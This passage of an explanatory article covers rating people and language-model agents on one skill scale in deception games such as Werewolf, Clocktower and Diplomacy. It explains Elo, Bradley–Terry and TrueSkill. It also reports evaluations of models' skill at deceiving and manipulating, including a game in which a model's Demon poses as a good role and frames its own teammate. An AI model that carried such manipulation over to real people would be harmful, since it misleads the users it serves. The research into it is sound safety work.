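# Rating people and language-model agents on one skill scale in social and strategic games

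## What does it mean to rate people and AI agents on one scale?

A rating, as in chess, is a number estimated from game results, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result when they meet. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, developed the best-known system for tournament players in the mid-twentieth century. On his scale, a 400-point lead means 10 to 1 odds of winning, a 200-point lead means about 3 to 1, and equal ratings mean an even game. Online game services adopted systems based on Elo's to match strangers of similar strength. More recently, AI researchers began using such ratings to compare language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by having them play one another as agents. Rating people and AI agents on the same scale is harder, especially in games where players bluff, bargain and lie.

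A recent case shows why somebody would want to rate people and AI agents on one scale. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower, a party game similar to Werewolf in which a secret evil minority tries to survive the votes of the good majority. In each game, copies of one model played the good team and copies of another played the evil team. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first, about 430 Elo points above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which means that Astra wins about 92% of the games between them. In one game against a good team of Claude Opus 5.5, Astra's lead player, the Demon, posed as an Investigator, a good role that learns who might be evil, and accused one of its own teammates, who had privately suggested the plan. The good players executed the teammate, confirmed that he had been evil, and trusted the Demon for the rest of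 the game, which they lost.

Astra might fool a table of people as well, but no people played in those games, and the 430-point gap is between two models.

Evaluators have practical reasons to rate models against people. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, explained that Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle added Werewolf to their public contests between models because it lets researchers test whether a model detects manipulation by others, and probe its own capacity for deception, before anything real is at stake. Bauer (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, argued that persuasion and deception online involve too many uncontrolled variables to study well, whereas a game has fixed rules and a clear outcome. The potential victims in both arguments are people, so evaluators would most like to know how models perform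 against people.

People are also attractive as a yardstick because they change more slowly than models. If every model became much better at lying and, at the same pace, at catching lies, ratings based only on games between models might not change. Human players also learn, but they aren't replaced by new ones every few months, so ratings against them could show the improvement.

### The missing zero

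The predicted result of a game depends only on the difference between two ratings, so adding 300 points to every player on a list changes no predictions. Games within a group therefore determine the gaps between its members' ratings but not the overall level, which somebody has to choose. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the Kaggle contests, gives the weakest model on its chess list a rating of 0. *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) starts all 18 of its models at 1500. The hobby leaderboard Clocktower Radio sets the average of its models at 1500, and the chess server Lichess starts every new human player at 1500. The use of the same number for models and people is an accident of convention.

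Clocktower Radio rated the model Kimi K2.6 at 1747, give or take 105. A club of human Clocktower players might keep its own list, also averaging 1500. If the average club member is as strong as the average model, Kimi should beat that member 81% of the time. If the average member is 400 points stronger than the average model, Kimi's chance drops to 29%, and if 400 points weaker, it rises to 98%. All three possibilities fit both groups' records equally well, and more games within either group would not help to choose between them. The offset is the unknown constant that would put one group's ratings on the other's scale, and only evidence linking the two groups can determine it.

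Ratings from different systems are hard to compare even when all the players are people. Lichess warns its users against comparing numbers between servers or chess federations, because the rating systems and the pools of players differ. Models' chess ratings have the same problem. After a Kaggle exhibition tournament in August 2025, Chessdom reported estimated human ratings of 1686 for OpenAI's o3 and 1395 for xAI's Grok. The Game Arena list rates o3 at 1009 and Grok 4 at 773. Each model's two ratings differ by more than 600 points, but the gap between the models is similar in both sources, at 291 and 236 points. By Chessdom's figures, o3 should score about 84% against Grok, and by Game Arena's, about 80%.

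Chess offers a partial solution. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also matched their models against Stockfish, a chess engine with adjustable skill levels, and used its approximate ratings on an outside list, CCRL, to calibrate their own. A player of known rating who links two sets of ratings in this way is called an anchor. The researchers warn that the calibration is less reliable outside the range of the engine levels. CCRL also rates chess engines, so comparing the models with people would require another link, from CCRL to human ratings. Werewolf has no comparable engine to use as an anchor.

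Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen (2024), in *Werewolf Arena*, built one of the first Werewolf contests for language models and said openly that they had the models play each other in order to evaluate "relative skills". Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, drew the consequence: the contest rates models relative to each other, and nobody can compare those ratings with human ability. (They took another route to a human comparison, through transcripts of separate human and model games.)

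Knowing the offset would not be quite enough either, because the order of the models might change when people join the game. In *Werewolf Arena*, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat GPT-4 in the final, and this seems to be partly because GPT-4's werewolves made long, formal, roundabout speeches that the Gemini villagers found suspicious. Both models also appeared to recognise each other's style, which gave away the teams because one model played all the werewolves and the other played all the villagers. The final had only ten games, so this is more an observation than a finding, and both models are now old. But Patel's games also use one model per team. A person might not notice the difference in style, or might find the long speeches reassuring.

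Cross-play, meaning games in which people and AI agents play each other, would settle the matter. With enough of it, people and agents form a mixed pool and can be rated together. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's conference poster lists a human baseline, from people playing with AIs, as something they still hope to add.

### The games

Werewolf, also known as Mafia, originated with Dimitry Davidoff in 1986. In Game Arena's version, eight players receive secret roles: two are Werewolves and six are villagers, including a Seer and a Doctor. The Werewolves know each other's roles, while each villager starts out knowing only their own. Each night the Werewolves choose a victim, the Seer learns one player's role, and the Doctor protects one player from attack. By day the survivors talk and then vote to exile someone. The village wins if it exiles both Werewolves, and the Werewolves win once they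 equal the remaining villagers in number.

The outcome depends almost entirely on what players tell each other. Bailis and colleagues simulated 100,000 games in which villagers exchanged no information, and the village won 1.2% of them. When the simulated Seer announced every Werewolf it found and the other villagers always believed it, the village won every game. Real games fall between these extremes because a Werewolf can also claim to be the Seer.

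Small rules also affect who wins. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had a single model play all eight seats in 500 games under each set of rules. The village won 73% of games under the standard rules. Its share fell to 57% when they stopped the Doctor from protecting himself or the same player two nights in a row, let tied votes spare everyone, and rotated the order of speaking and voting. So a player's results depend partly on the role effect, the advantage or disadvantage of a seat or side regardless of who occupies it.

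Werewolf belongs to a family of hidden-role games, in which some players secretly work against the rest:

- Blood on the Clocktower gives nearly everyone a special power, and some of the information that players receive is false.
- Among Us is a video game that researchers have turned into text. Crewmates carry out tasks around a map while Impostors kill them and fake tasks of their own, and *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the meetings in which the players discuss their suspicions and vote to eject someone.
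- In Secret Hitler a liberal majority faces a fascist minority who know each other. The players elect governments that choose policies in secret, so a fascist can always blame the cards.
- In Avalon players vote on who goes on each mission, and hidden traitors can make a mission fail.

In Diplomacy, seven players command the great powers of Europe before the First World War. Everyone knows who controls each power, but the players negotiate in private before each turn and then write their orders in secret. All the orders take effect at the same moment. Armies and fleets seldom advance without support from a neighbour, so a player needs allies, but no rule makes anyone keep a promise. The game has no dice. A player wins outright by holding 18 of the 34 supply centres, and many games end in a draw among the survivors.

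Heads-up poker is played between two players. In the usual form, no-limit Texas hold'em, each player holds two private cards, both share up to five face-up cards, and they bet in rounds, for any amount up to all their chips. A player who bets strongly on a weak hand may mislead the other into folding without saying a word. In Game Arena's version, the models could not talk to each other. Because luck has a large effect on results, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had each pair of models play 20,000 hands. They dealt every sequence of cards twice, with the seats swapped, and measured winnings in big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per 100 hands.

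### Three questions for one number

A rating most directly measures who wins among a particular set of players, at a particular game, under particular rules. A language model's rating also depends on its harness, which is the software, prompts, memory and time limits through which it plays. Ratings depend on the opponents too. Grok 4 finished third of ten in Game Arena's poker, with average winnings of 27 big blinds per 100 hands, but it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It placed third because it won by large margins in favourable pairings, including 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, the weakest player in the field. It would have done worse in a pool without such weak opponents. Skill also does not always carry over from one game to another. Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranked first in standard chess and Werewolf but came eighth in poker, where it lost money.

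Who would win against people in general is a separate question, and answering it requires cross-play and a decision about which people to include. Newcomers recruited for an afternoon, club regulars and champions are different opponents. The same person is also a different opponent in a first game against an agent than in a twentieth. A score against one of these groups is informative about the others only to the extent that someone has tested whether results carry over.

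Many safety researchers study these games to learn who is better at manipulating. Manipulation here means changing what others believe or do, to one's own advantage, by misleading them or bypassing their judgement. *Among Them* (Idziejczak and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar idea in the European Union's AI Act, which refers to systems that use purposefully deceptive techniques to distort a person's behaviour and ability to make an informed decision. Lying is narrower, and Golechha and Garriga-Alonso define it as intentionally stating something false. They count as deception any statement or action, true or false, that aims to mislead and gain an advantage, so an Impostor who steers the discussion towards a true but irrelevant fact deceives without lying. Manipulation includes deception as well as pressure that wears down judgement. It doesn't include honest persuasion, so a Seer who truthfully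 names a Werewolf isn't manipulating anyone, even if this changes every vote.

Evaluators often infer skill at manipulation directly from wins. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso compute a "Deception Elo" from how often a model wins as an Impostor, because they consider deception and its detection central to winning. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* ranks seven models at Werewolf, with GPT-5 first, and treats a model's rating as a wolf as a measure of manipulation and its rating as a villager as a measure of resistance to manipulation. Separate ratings by role are better than a single rating, and a model that keeps winning as a wolf against attentive opponents is probably misleading them somehow.

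Still, players can win without persuading anyone. In the Among Us set-up, the Impostors also win if the game reaches its limit of 50 steps, regardless of what the other players believe. Foaster notes that most of its models, when playing as wolves, depend on village mistakes or chaos to survive. Idziejczak and colleagues criticize earlier studies for judging persuasiveness by win ratios without describing the persuasion techniques in any detail. Win ratios can also understate persuasive skill, since a wolf that misleads the whole village for two days and then loses because its partner blurts out the wrong name scores the same as a wolf nobody ever believed.

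## How do Elo, Bradley–Terry and TrueSkill turn results into ratings?

Bradley–Terry, Elo and TrueSkill convert a rating difference into a chance of winning in nearly the same way. They differ mainly in how they fit the ratings to the results. Bradley–Terry uses all the games together, while Elo and TrueSkill update the ratings after each game. TrueSkill also tracks how uncertain each rating is.

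### Bradley–Terry: all the games at once

Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022). Each player has a positive strength, and A's chance of beating B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

A player of strength 3 therefore beats a player of strength 1 in three games out of four. Rating lists use the logarithm of the strength instead. If a = 10^(R_A/400), and likewise for B, the same formula becomes

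P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

which is the curve behind every Elo prediction so far. An extra 400 points multiplies a player's strength by ten.

In practice nobody knows the strengths, only the results. The usual method is to choose the ratings that make the actual results as likely as possible. The likelihood is the product, over all games, of the probability of what happened in each. Its logarithm is easier to work with:

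log-likelihood = Σ w_AB × ln P(A beats B)

Here w_AB is the number of times A beat B, and the sum includes every pair in both directions.

Suppose an agent wins 30 of its 40 games against a person. If p is the agent's chance of winning a game, the likelihood of this record is proportional to p³⁰(1 − p)¹⁰, which peaks at p = 0.75. That means odds of 3 to 1, which give the agent an estimated lead of 400 × log₁₀(3) ≈ 191 Elo points. The record is about 190 times as likely with this lead as with equal ratings.

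With more players, the best ratings are those that give every player as many expected wins as actual wins. Zermelo found a simple way to compute them. His method starts with any strengths, say 1 for everybody. For each of a player's opponents, it divides the number of games the two played against each other by the sum of their strengths, then adds up the results. It divides the player's wins by that total to get a new strength, and repeats the process for everyone until the strengths settle. In the example, the total is 40/2 = 20 for both players, so the agent's new strength is 30/20 = 1.5 and the person's is 10/20 = 0.5. The ratio is 3 to 1 after one round. Larger pools take more rounds, sometimes many more.

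The model can also compare players who have never met. Suppose the same person wins 20 of 30 games against a friend who has never played the agent. Odds of 2 to 1 are worth 120 points, which puts the agent 311 points above the friend. The odds multiply to 6 to 1, so the agent should win 86% of its games against the friend. A list of people and agents relies on this kind of inference because most pairs will never play.

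The best lead isn't always finite. If the agent had won all 40 games, every increase in its lead would make the record a little more likely. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) gives the general condition for a unique solution, up to the arbitrary zero. However the players are divided into two groups, each group must have beaten the other at least once. In a mixed pool, one such division is between people and agents, so if the agents have won every game against people, the data give a lower bound on the offset but no upper bound.

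### How certain is a lead?

Forty games is not many, and the agent's 30 wins might partly be luck. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, follows from two facts. The share of games won has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n) in n independent games. The lead is 400 × log₁₀(p/(1 − p)), which is the same as 173.7 × ln(p/(1 − p)), so a small error in p becomes an error 173.7/(p(1 − p)) times as large in the lead. Multiplying the two gives

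standard error of the lead = 173.7 / √(n p (1 − p))

For 30 wins in 40 games, n p (1 − p) is 7.5 and the standard error is about 63 points. The 95% interval, plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 67 to 315 points, so the agent's real chance of winning could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 86%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many games.

One-sided contests give less precise estimates. An agent that wins 38 of 40 games leads by 512 points, with a standard error of 126, because the estimate depends heavily on the two losses. Errors also accumulate along a chain of opponents. The agent's 311-point lead over the friend has a standard error of about 92 points because it includes the uncertainty of both links in the chain.

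To estimate the error in a whole list of ratings, evaluators generally use the bootstrap. They draw games at random from the record, with replacement, until they have as many as in the original, and then recompute all the ratings. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes repeating this 1,000 times and reporting the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also bootstrapped their intervals, after fitting Bradley–Terry to 40 chess games per pair of models and counting a draw as half a win. The interval for a single rating depends on which player's rating the evaluator fixed at zero, because that rating cannot have any error. The interval for the difference between two ratings is therefore safer to read.

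### Elo: one game at a time

Elo's method needs only the two players' current ratings and the result of the game they have just played:

new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

S is the player's score: 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. E is the expected score, which current versions of Elo calculate from the Bradley–Terry curve. K sets how far one game can move a rating. Chess has traditionally used a K of 16 for experienced players and 32 for novices.

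If an agent is rated 1700 and a person 1500, the agent's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)) = 0.76. With K = 32, if the person wins, the agent loses 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, and drops to 1676, while the person rises to 1524. If the agent wins, it gains only about 8 points, and the person loses the same number, because the agent was the favorite. An agent that wins 76% of these games gains 8 points about three times as often as it loses 24, so its rating stays the same on average.

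Elo and Bradley–Terry agree for a deeper reason as well. The slope of the log-likelihood of one game, with respect to a player's rating, is (ln 10/400) × (S − E). Elo's update is therefore a step uphill on the Bradley–Terry likelihood, using only the latest game, with K as the size of the step. In machine learning this is stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step, as Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024) note in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*. (Elo himself used a bell curve instead of this one, and *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021) shows that with his curve the update is not exactly such a step.)

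Because Elo uses a fixed step, its ratings depend on the order of the games. In the earlier example, the agent wins 30 of 40 games against a person. If both start at 1500 and K stays at 32, the agent finishes 368 points ahead when its ten losses all come first, but 49 points behind when they all come last. Bradley–Terry gives the agent a 191-point lead in both cases.

Losses are unlikely to be bunched that neatly, but ordinary shuffling can also affect the ratings. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) simulated 1,000 comparisons between two language models and reshuffled the same results many times. When one model won 60% or more of the comparisons, the ratings were stable. When the two were nearly equal, a single ordering could rank the weaker model higher, especially with a large K. Averaging over at least 100 orderings largely fixed this.

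Elo ratings keep fluctuating no matter how many games are played. If an agent has a constant 75% chance of beating the same person and K is 32, its rating lead fluctuates around 191 points with a standard deviation of roughly 75. Reducing K to 8 roughly halves the fluctuation, but the ratings then take about four times as long to get close to the right values. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti prove that the average of a player's Elo ratings over time comes close to the true value, so a rating list could report that average instead of the latest rating.

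If a language model does not change between games, evaluators can fit Bradley–Terry to the whole record and have little reason to accept Elo's drawbacks. But people do change, and a method that gives recent games more weight will follow an improving player better than one that weights all games equally. A single K therefore can't suit a pool that contains both people and unchanging models.

### TrueSkill: a rating with its own uncertainty

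Microsoft built TrueSkill to match players on Xbox Live, its gaming service, where newcomers needed a usable rating quickly and many games involved teams. *TrueSkill*, by Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, replaced the single number with a bell curve for each player. The curve's mean, μ, is the best guess of the player's skill, and its standard deviation, σ, measures the uncertainty of that guess. A newcomer starts with μ = 25 and σ = 25/3, or about 8.33, so the starting curve has almost all of its probability between 0 and 50.

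In TrueSkill, a player's performance in any one game differs from their skill by a random amount with standard deviation β, and the player with the higher performance wins. Xbox Live set β at half the initial σ, or 4.17. If the skills were known exactly, a lead of 4.17 points would give a 76% chance of winning, about the same as a lead of 200 Elo points.

After a game, the system asks which skills would make the result likely, and combines the answer with its earlier beliefs by Bayes' rule. The exact result is no longer a bell curve, so TrueSkill substitutes the closest one. For two players and no draws, the calculation goes as follows:

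1. Add up all the uncertainty about the difference in performance: c² = 2β² + σ²(winner) + σ²(loser).
2. Measure how expected the result was: t = (μ(winner) − μ(loser)) / c.
3. Compute v = φ(t)/Φ(t), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at t and Φ is the area to its left. An upset makes t negative and v large.
4. Raise the winner's mean by v × σ²(winner)/c, and lower the loser's by v × σ²(loser)/c.
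5. Multiply each player's σ² by 1 − w × σ²/c², where w = v(v + t).

If two newcomers play one decisive game, step 1 gives c = 13.2. Here t is 0 and v is 0.80, so each mean moves by 69.4/13.2 × 0.80, or 4.2 points. The winner rises to 29.2 and the loser falls to 20.8, while both uncertainties fall from 8.33 to 7.2. An example in the TrueSkill documentation, which uses the standard Python package, puts the winner at 29.4 because the package allows for draws by default, making a clear win slightly stronger evidence.

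After that one game, TrueSkill would give the winner a 76% chance in a rematch, whereas Elo with K = 32 would give 55%. TrueSkill's ratings move this far because it assumes at the outset that strangers differ a lot in skill and that luck is modest by comparison. This may be sensible for shooting games on Xbox, but Herbrich and colleagues noticed that games of chance have a much narrower spread of skill. In a hidden-role game, where the result depends a good deal on a random draw of roles, the Xbox settings could easily move ratings too far after a few early wins.

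The size of the step also depends on how uncertain each player's rating is. Suppose a new person beats an established agent whose mean is also 25 but whose σ is only 1. The person gains 5.4 points and the agent loses less than 0.1. This suits a mixed pool, because the agent may have played thousands of games and one surprise should barely affect its rating.

Rating team games also requires assuming that a team's performance is the sum of its members' performances. If two newcomers beat two others, each winner gains about 3.0 points, instead of 4.2 for a one-on-one win, because the result is weaker evidence of any one player's skill. Teammates' ratings change in proportion to their σ². If two people always play on the same team, nobody can tell from the results which of them is better. Microsoft Research estimates that a reliable rating takes at least 12 games in one-on-one play, 46 in four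 against four, and 91 in eight against eight, and up to three times as many in practice.

TrueSkill's assumption that a team's skill is the sum of its members' skills can be wrong. Across all games in one four-a-side category of the shooter Halo 2, TrueSkill predicted the wrong winner slightly more often than Elo did (35.2% against 34.9%), although it did better in the other three categories. It was also worse than Elo at identifying even matches in that category, and Herbrich and colleagues suspected that the team assumption was the cause. The assumption would fail in Werewolf. Six average villagers have a total skill of 150 and two average Werewolves a total of 50, so TrueSkill would predict a village win in practically every game. In Game Arena's tests, the village won far less often than that. Anyone using TrueSkill for Werewolf has to correct for the role effect.

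In games without teams, TrueSkill compares each player with the next in the finishing order. Elo must be extended to handle more than two players. *Ranking and Matchmaking* (Graepel and Herbrich, 2006) suggests treating the game as a set of two-player matches and averaging the updates. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used an Elo model to rank people and agents in seven-player games.

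Xbox leaderboards show a conservative score, μ − 3σ, instead of μ. The player's skill almost certainly exceeds this score. A newcomer's score is 25 − 25 = 0. After the single game above, the winner's score is 7.6 and the loser's is −0.8. The conservative score is meant to keep someone with two lucky wins off the top of the list, and it works well when everybody can play as much as they like.

TrueSkill's conservative score, the mean minus three times the uncertainty σ, is unfair to people in a mixed pool. For example, an agent that has played all week might have a mean of 30 and a σ of 1, while a person who has played a dozen games has the same mean but a σ of 4. The agent's conservative score is then 27 and the person's is 18, even though their estimated skill is the same. Anyone comparing people with agents should look at the means and uncertainties separately.

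### Assumptions that people and language models strain

Bradley–Terry and the usual justification for Elo both assume that a player's strength is fixed, while TrueSkill allows it to drift slowly. All three assume that once the players' strengths are known, the result of one game doesn't help predict the result of another. They also put all strengths on a single line, so leads add up. If an agent is 191 points above a person who is 120 points above a friend, the agent must be 311 points above the friend.

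People most obviously violate the assumption of fixed strength, because they learn with practice and tire in a long session. Winn, in *Allowing the skills to vary*, says it is a common misconception that updating after every game is enough to track such changes. A Bayesian system without drift treats a player's skill as unchanging, and its uncertainty about that skill steadily shrinks. In Winn's simulation of 100 players, the estimate for one player who kept improving fell further and further behind. Increasing σ slightly before each game lets the estimate follow changes in skill. With Xbox Live's cautious setting, Microsoft Research says, the system would need 50 to 100 games to follow a substantial change. A person who plays an agent 20 times and learns its habits by the tenth game would finish playing before the rating caught up.

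A language model's strength can change from game to game, even though its weights stay the same, if the harness lets it see earlier games. In Game Arena's poker, a model could read the full history of up to 100 hands against the same opponent, including the cards both players had held. If it learned anything from them, its strength rose during the session and fell back at the start of the next one.

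A rated "player" can be a group of people. *TextArena* (Guertler, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) let people and models play dozens of text games online and rated them with TrueSkill. Each model has its own rating, but all the people share one, under the name "Humanity". The strength of this combined player varies with who logs in, and playing more games won't make it constant.

The assumption that results are independent fits language models less well than people. Ten copies of one model playing Werewolf are likely to believe the same lie, whereas ten people would make more varied mistakes. An argument that fools one copy will probably fool the others. Different models can share habits too. In chess, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that all their models, though from different companies, favoured the Sicilian Defence, so they added a second contest with 20 assigned openings to get more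 variety. In poker, they bootstrapped whole 100-hand episodes instead of single hands, because hands from the same episode are related.

Ignoring such links makes a rating look more certain than it is. If the agent's 40 games carried only as much information as 20 independent ones (an effective sample size of 20), the standard error of its lead would be 90 points, not 63. Fatigue causes a milder form of the same problem, since a person who is tired in one game will probably still be tired in the next.

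Teams of copies also break TrueSkill's assumption that teammates' performances vary independently. If six villagers have independent good and bad days, their total performance has a standard deviation of about 2.4β, because most of the variation cancels out. If six copies all have the same good or bad day, the standard deviation is 6β. A team of copies should therefore win more often as the underdog, and lose more often as the favorite, than TrueSkill predicts.

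TrueSkill also assumes that everyone's performance varies by the same amount, β. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, tested this indirectly by rating language models on the human scale of Codeforces, a programming contest site, comparing each model's results with those of the people who had entered the same contests. Over three runs of the same eight contests, Kimi K2's average rating stayed between 1919 and 1948, while MiniMax-M2's average was 1832 in one run and 1483 in another. Three runs are too few to measure a spread reliably, but a single value of β for both models looks doubtful.

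A single skill scale should give a model about the same rating whichever group of people it competes against. In the same experiment, however, DeepSeek v3.1 got 2070 in Codeforces' Division 2 contests and 948 in Division 4 contests, which have easier problems and different entrants. A single scale can also fail completely when A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A.

Elo can predict well despite these failures. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested Bradley–Terry on eight sets of results, including chess, Go, tennis, StarCraft and people's votes between chatbots. Under Bradley–Terry, only the difference between two ratings should matter. For most of the sets, they estimated ratings from some of the games and checked whether using the two ratings separately improved predictions for the rest. They rejected Bradley–Terry in all eight sets, but with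 millions of games, as in chess, a test like this will detect even trivial departures from the model. Their comparison of predictions is more useful. In six of the eight sets, Elo and its close relatives predicted the next game better than more flexible methods that can represent cycles. In tennis, Elo's average error was 0.624, on a measure where always giving each player a 50% chance scores 0.693. A method that recorded each pair's past results scored 0.682, since most pairs of players had hardly met.

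The flexible methods did better in the card game Hearthstone, where the data covered only 27 competitors with about 4,600 games each. A mixed pool is likely to have both kinds of data, with a few agents that play each other thousands of times and many people who play a few games each. A single number per person is probably the best anyone can do. But if nearly all the games are between agents, a low average error mostly shows that the ratings predict those games. The ratings could still be badly wrong about the few games between agents and people.

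## How have people and agents been placed on one rating list?

Evaluators have put people and agents on one rating list in three ways. Some give every person and every agent a separate rating, some group all people under a single entry, and some add an agent to an online game's ladder, the running list of its players' ratings. In all three designs, people and agents play in the same games, so the results contain some evidence about the offset between their ratings. The designs differ greatly in how much they reveal about the people.

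### A separate rating for everyone

The fullest example is the tournament that Bakhtin and colleagues held in 2022 to test Diplomacy agents developed mainly at Meta. They used the no-press version of the game, in which players cannot talk and can only signal their intentions through their moves. The resulting list therefore measures no skill in verbal persuasion. (Cicero, another of Meta's Diplomacy agents, did negotiate in English.)

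The 62 human participants came from Diplomacy mailing lists and the website webDiplomacy, and ranged from beginners to experts. They played 200 games, each with six people and one agent. Everybody knew that one player was an agent but not which one, so the people could not simply gang up on it. The participants received hourly pay instead of prizes, which removed a reason to collude.

Four agents played 50 games each. DORA had learned entirely by playing against itself. BRBot had learned the best replies to a model of human play. Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High also learned through self-play, but their training penalised departures from the way people play, more strongly for Diplodocus-High.

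To keep games to a few hours, the rules allowed five minutes per turn and ended each unfinished game at a random point from the game year 1909 onwards. The survivors then shared the points in proportion to the square of the number of supply centres each held. For example, three survivors with 16, 10 and 8 centres would get 61%, 24% and 15%. The average score in a seven-player game is one seventh, or 14.3%.

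To turn these scores into ratings, Bakhtin and colleagues extended Bradley–Terry to seven players:

expected share of player i = 10^((R_i + B_i)/400) / Σ 10^((R_j + B_j)/400)

Here R is a player's rating, B is the role effect of the country they were playing, and the sum covers all seven players in the game. With two players and no country terms, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula. The researchers estimated the country terms from the same 200 games. France had the highest at +59 rating points and England the lowest at −43, with Turkey at +27, Germany at +18, Russia at −16, Italy at −21 and Austria at −24. Among seven equally rated players, the one playing France should score about 20% of the game's points and the one playing England 11%. A player who often drew France therefore needs a higher score to earn the same rating.

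The model also includes a prior, which is the assumption, before any games, that ratings follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of about 350 points. This pulls every rating towards 0, especially for people with few games, and stops a player who never scores from falling without limit. The person in last place averaged 1% over seven games. Against opponents rated 0, the formula alone would give that score a rating of about −490, but the prior kept it at −187.

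The list ranks the 43 participants, 39 people and four agents, who played at least five games. These are some of its entries, with one standard error for each average score:

| Rank | Player | Rating | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diplodocus-High | 181 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| 2 | Person | 162 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| 3 | Diplodocus-Low | 152 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| 4 | Person | 138 | 22% ± 9% | 7 |
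| 5 | Person | 136 | 22% ± 3% | 57 |
| 6 | BRBot | 119 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| 32 | DORA | −20 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |
| 43 | Person | −187 | 1% ± 1% | 7 |

An agent came first, but Bakhtin and colleagues said the margins of error were too large for the results to show conclusively that Diplodocus was better than the best people. They claimed only that it played at least at the level of the experts in this group. The standard errors in the table convert to roughly 35 rating points for Diplodocus-High and 55 for the top-ranked person, so the 19-point gap between them has a standard error of about 65, and the person could easily be the stronger player.

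The prior also helps the agent a little, because it pulls a rating based on 13 games down further than one based on 50. By a rough calculation, the gap would be only about 7 points without the prior. Two other people had higher average scores than either Diplodocus agent, but one (35%) had played only two games and the other (29%) only one. On the other hand, the top-ranked person had the best of 39 noisy results, so luck probably contributed to that person's rank.

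The tournament's contractor also mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. The players had been told when to expect the end, and the agents had trained for it, but nobody knows whom the mistake helped.

Three expert players also each reviewed seven games per agent, without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, but they disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional", while another called it "very weak".

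Every game had exactly one agent, so the agents never played each other. The list compares them through the people they all played, and puts Diplodocus-High 62 points above BRBot. The comparison assumes that an agent's results against people are a fair guide to how it would do against another agent.

Bakhtin and colleagues also ran games among agents only, which give some support to that assumption. The two Diplodocus agents averaged 28% and 29%, BRBot 18% and DORA 13%. The order was broadly the same as in the human tournament, but BRBot was about 10 percentage points behind Diplodocus instead of three or four. They concluded that the human tournament alone did not clearly separate BRBot from Diplodocus.

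The main advantage of separate ratings is that they show the spread among people as well as the gap between people and agents. DORA's score of 13% is close to average, but 28 of the 39 people ranked above it and 11 below.

However, this design takes a lot of people's time. These 200 games filled 1,200 human seats for a few hours each, and most of the individual ratings are still rough.

### One entry for all people

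A public website cannot expect each visitor to play 50 games. TextArena avoids this problem by rating all human players as one entry, "Humanity", which Guertler and colleagues describe as a natural benchmark for the models. By the time of their paper, 283 models had played on the site. Players have a separate rating for each game (TextArena, *How We Calculate TrueSkill*), so the site does not assume that someone good at one game is good at another. But within each game, human beginners and experts share one rating.

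Suppose the visitors to such a site are novices with a true rating of 1300 and experts with a true rating of 1700. An agent with a true rating of 1500 beats the novices 76% of the time and the experts 24% of the time. Its lead over the pooled human entry depends on who turns up:

| Share of games against novices | Agent's win rate | Agent's apparent lead over people |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 71% | +154 points |
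| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 29% | −154 points |

Each player's skill is the same in every row. If members of a chess club start playing on the site, the human entry will rise and the agent will seem to have got worse. Two identical agents could also be rated 307 points apart if one played mostly novices and the other mostly experts, unless games between the agents corrected the error.

Pooling also distorts the gaps between agents. A second agent with a true rating of 1900 would win 86% of its games against an even mix of these novices and experts, which implies a lead of 322 points over the human entry. The first agent's lead is 0, so comparing the two through the pooled entry puts them 322 points apart, almost a fifth less than their true gap of 400.

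A pooled entry can estimate how an agent does against the visitors it met, but not how many people, if any, are better than the agent. An agent that beats every novice and loses to every expert can have the same record as one that is evenly matched with everybody. TrueSkill's uncertainty about "Humanity" can also mislead, because it shrinks as games accumulate even if the mix of visitors keeps changing. A site could avoid most of these problems by keeping an anonymous identifier for each player. Evaluators could then rate regular visitors separately and group the rest by experience.

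Another problem for any mixed list is that language models sometimes lose by running out of time or repeatedly making illegal moves. If a model forfeits 30% of its games against people and wins 60% of the others, its overall win rate is 42%. It then appears 56 points weaker than its opponents when forfeits are counted and 70 points stronger when they are left out, and both numbers are useful.

*A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* models early endings separately from wins, draws and losses. It applies this method to about 38,000 TextArena matches, including some with human players, and estimates both how reliably a model finishes games and how well it plays the ones it finishes. *MINDGAMES* (2026), which covers a contest between language-model agents, offers a simpler rule. If more than about 30% of games end in errors, and the typical failure comes before the game reaches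 half its expected length, a high rank mainly reflects surviving other players' failures.

### An agent on a human ladder

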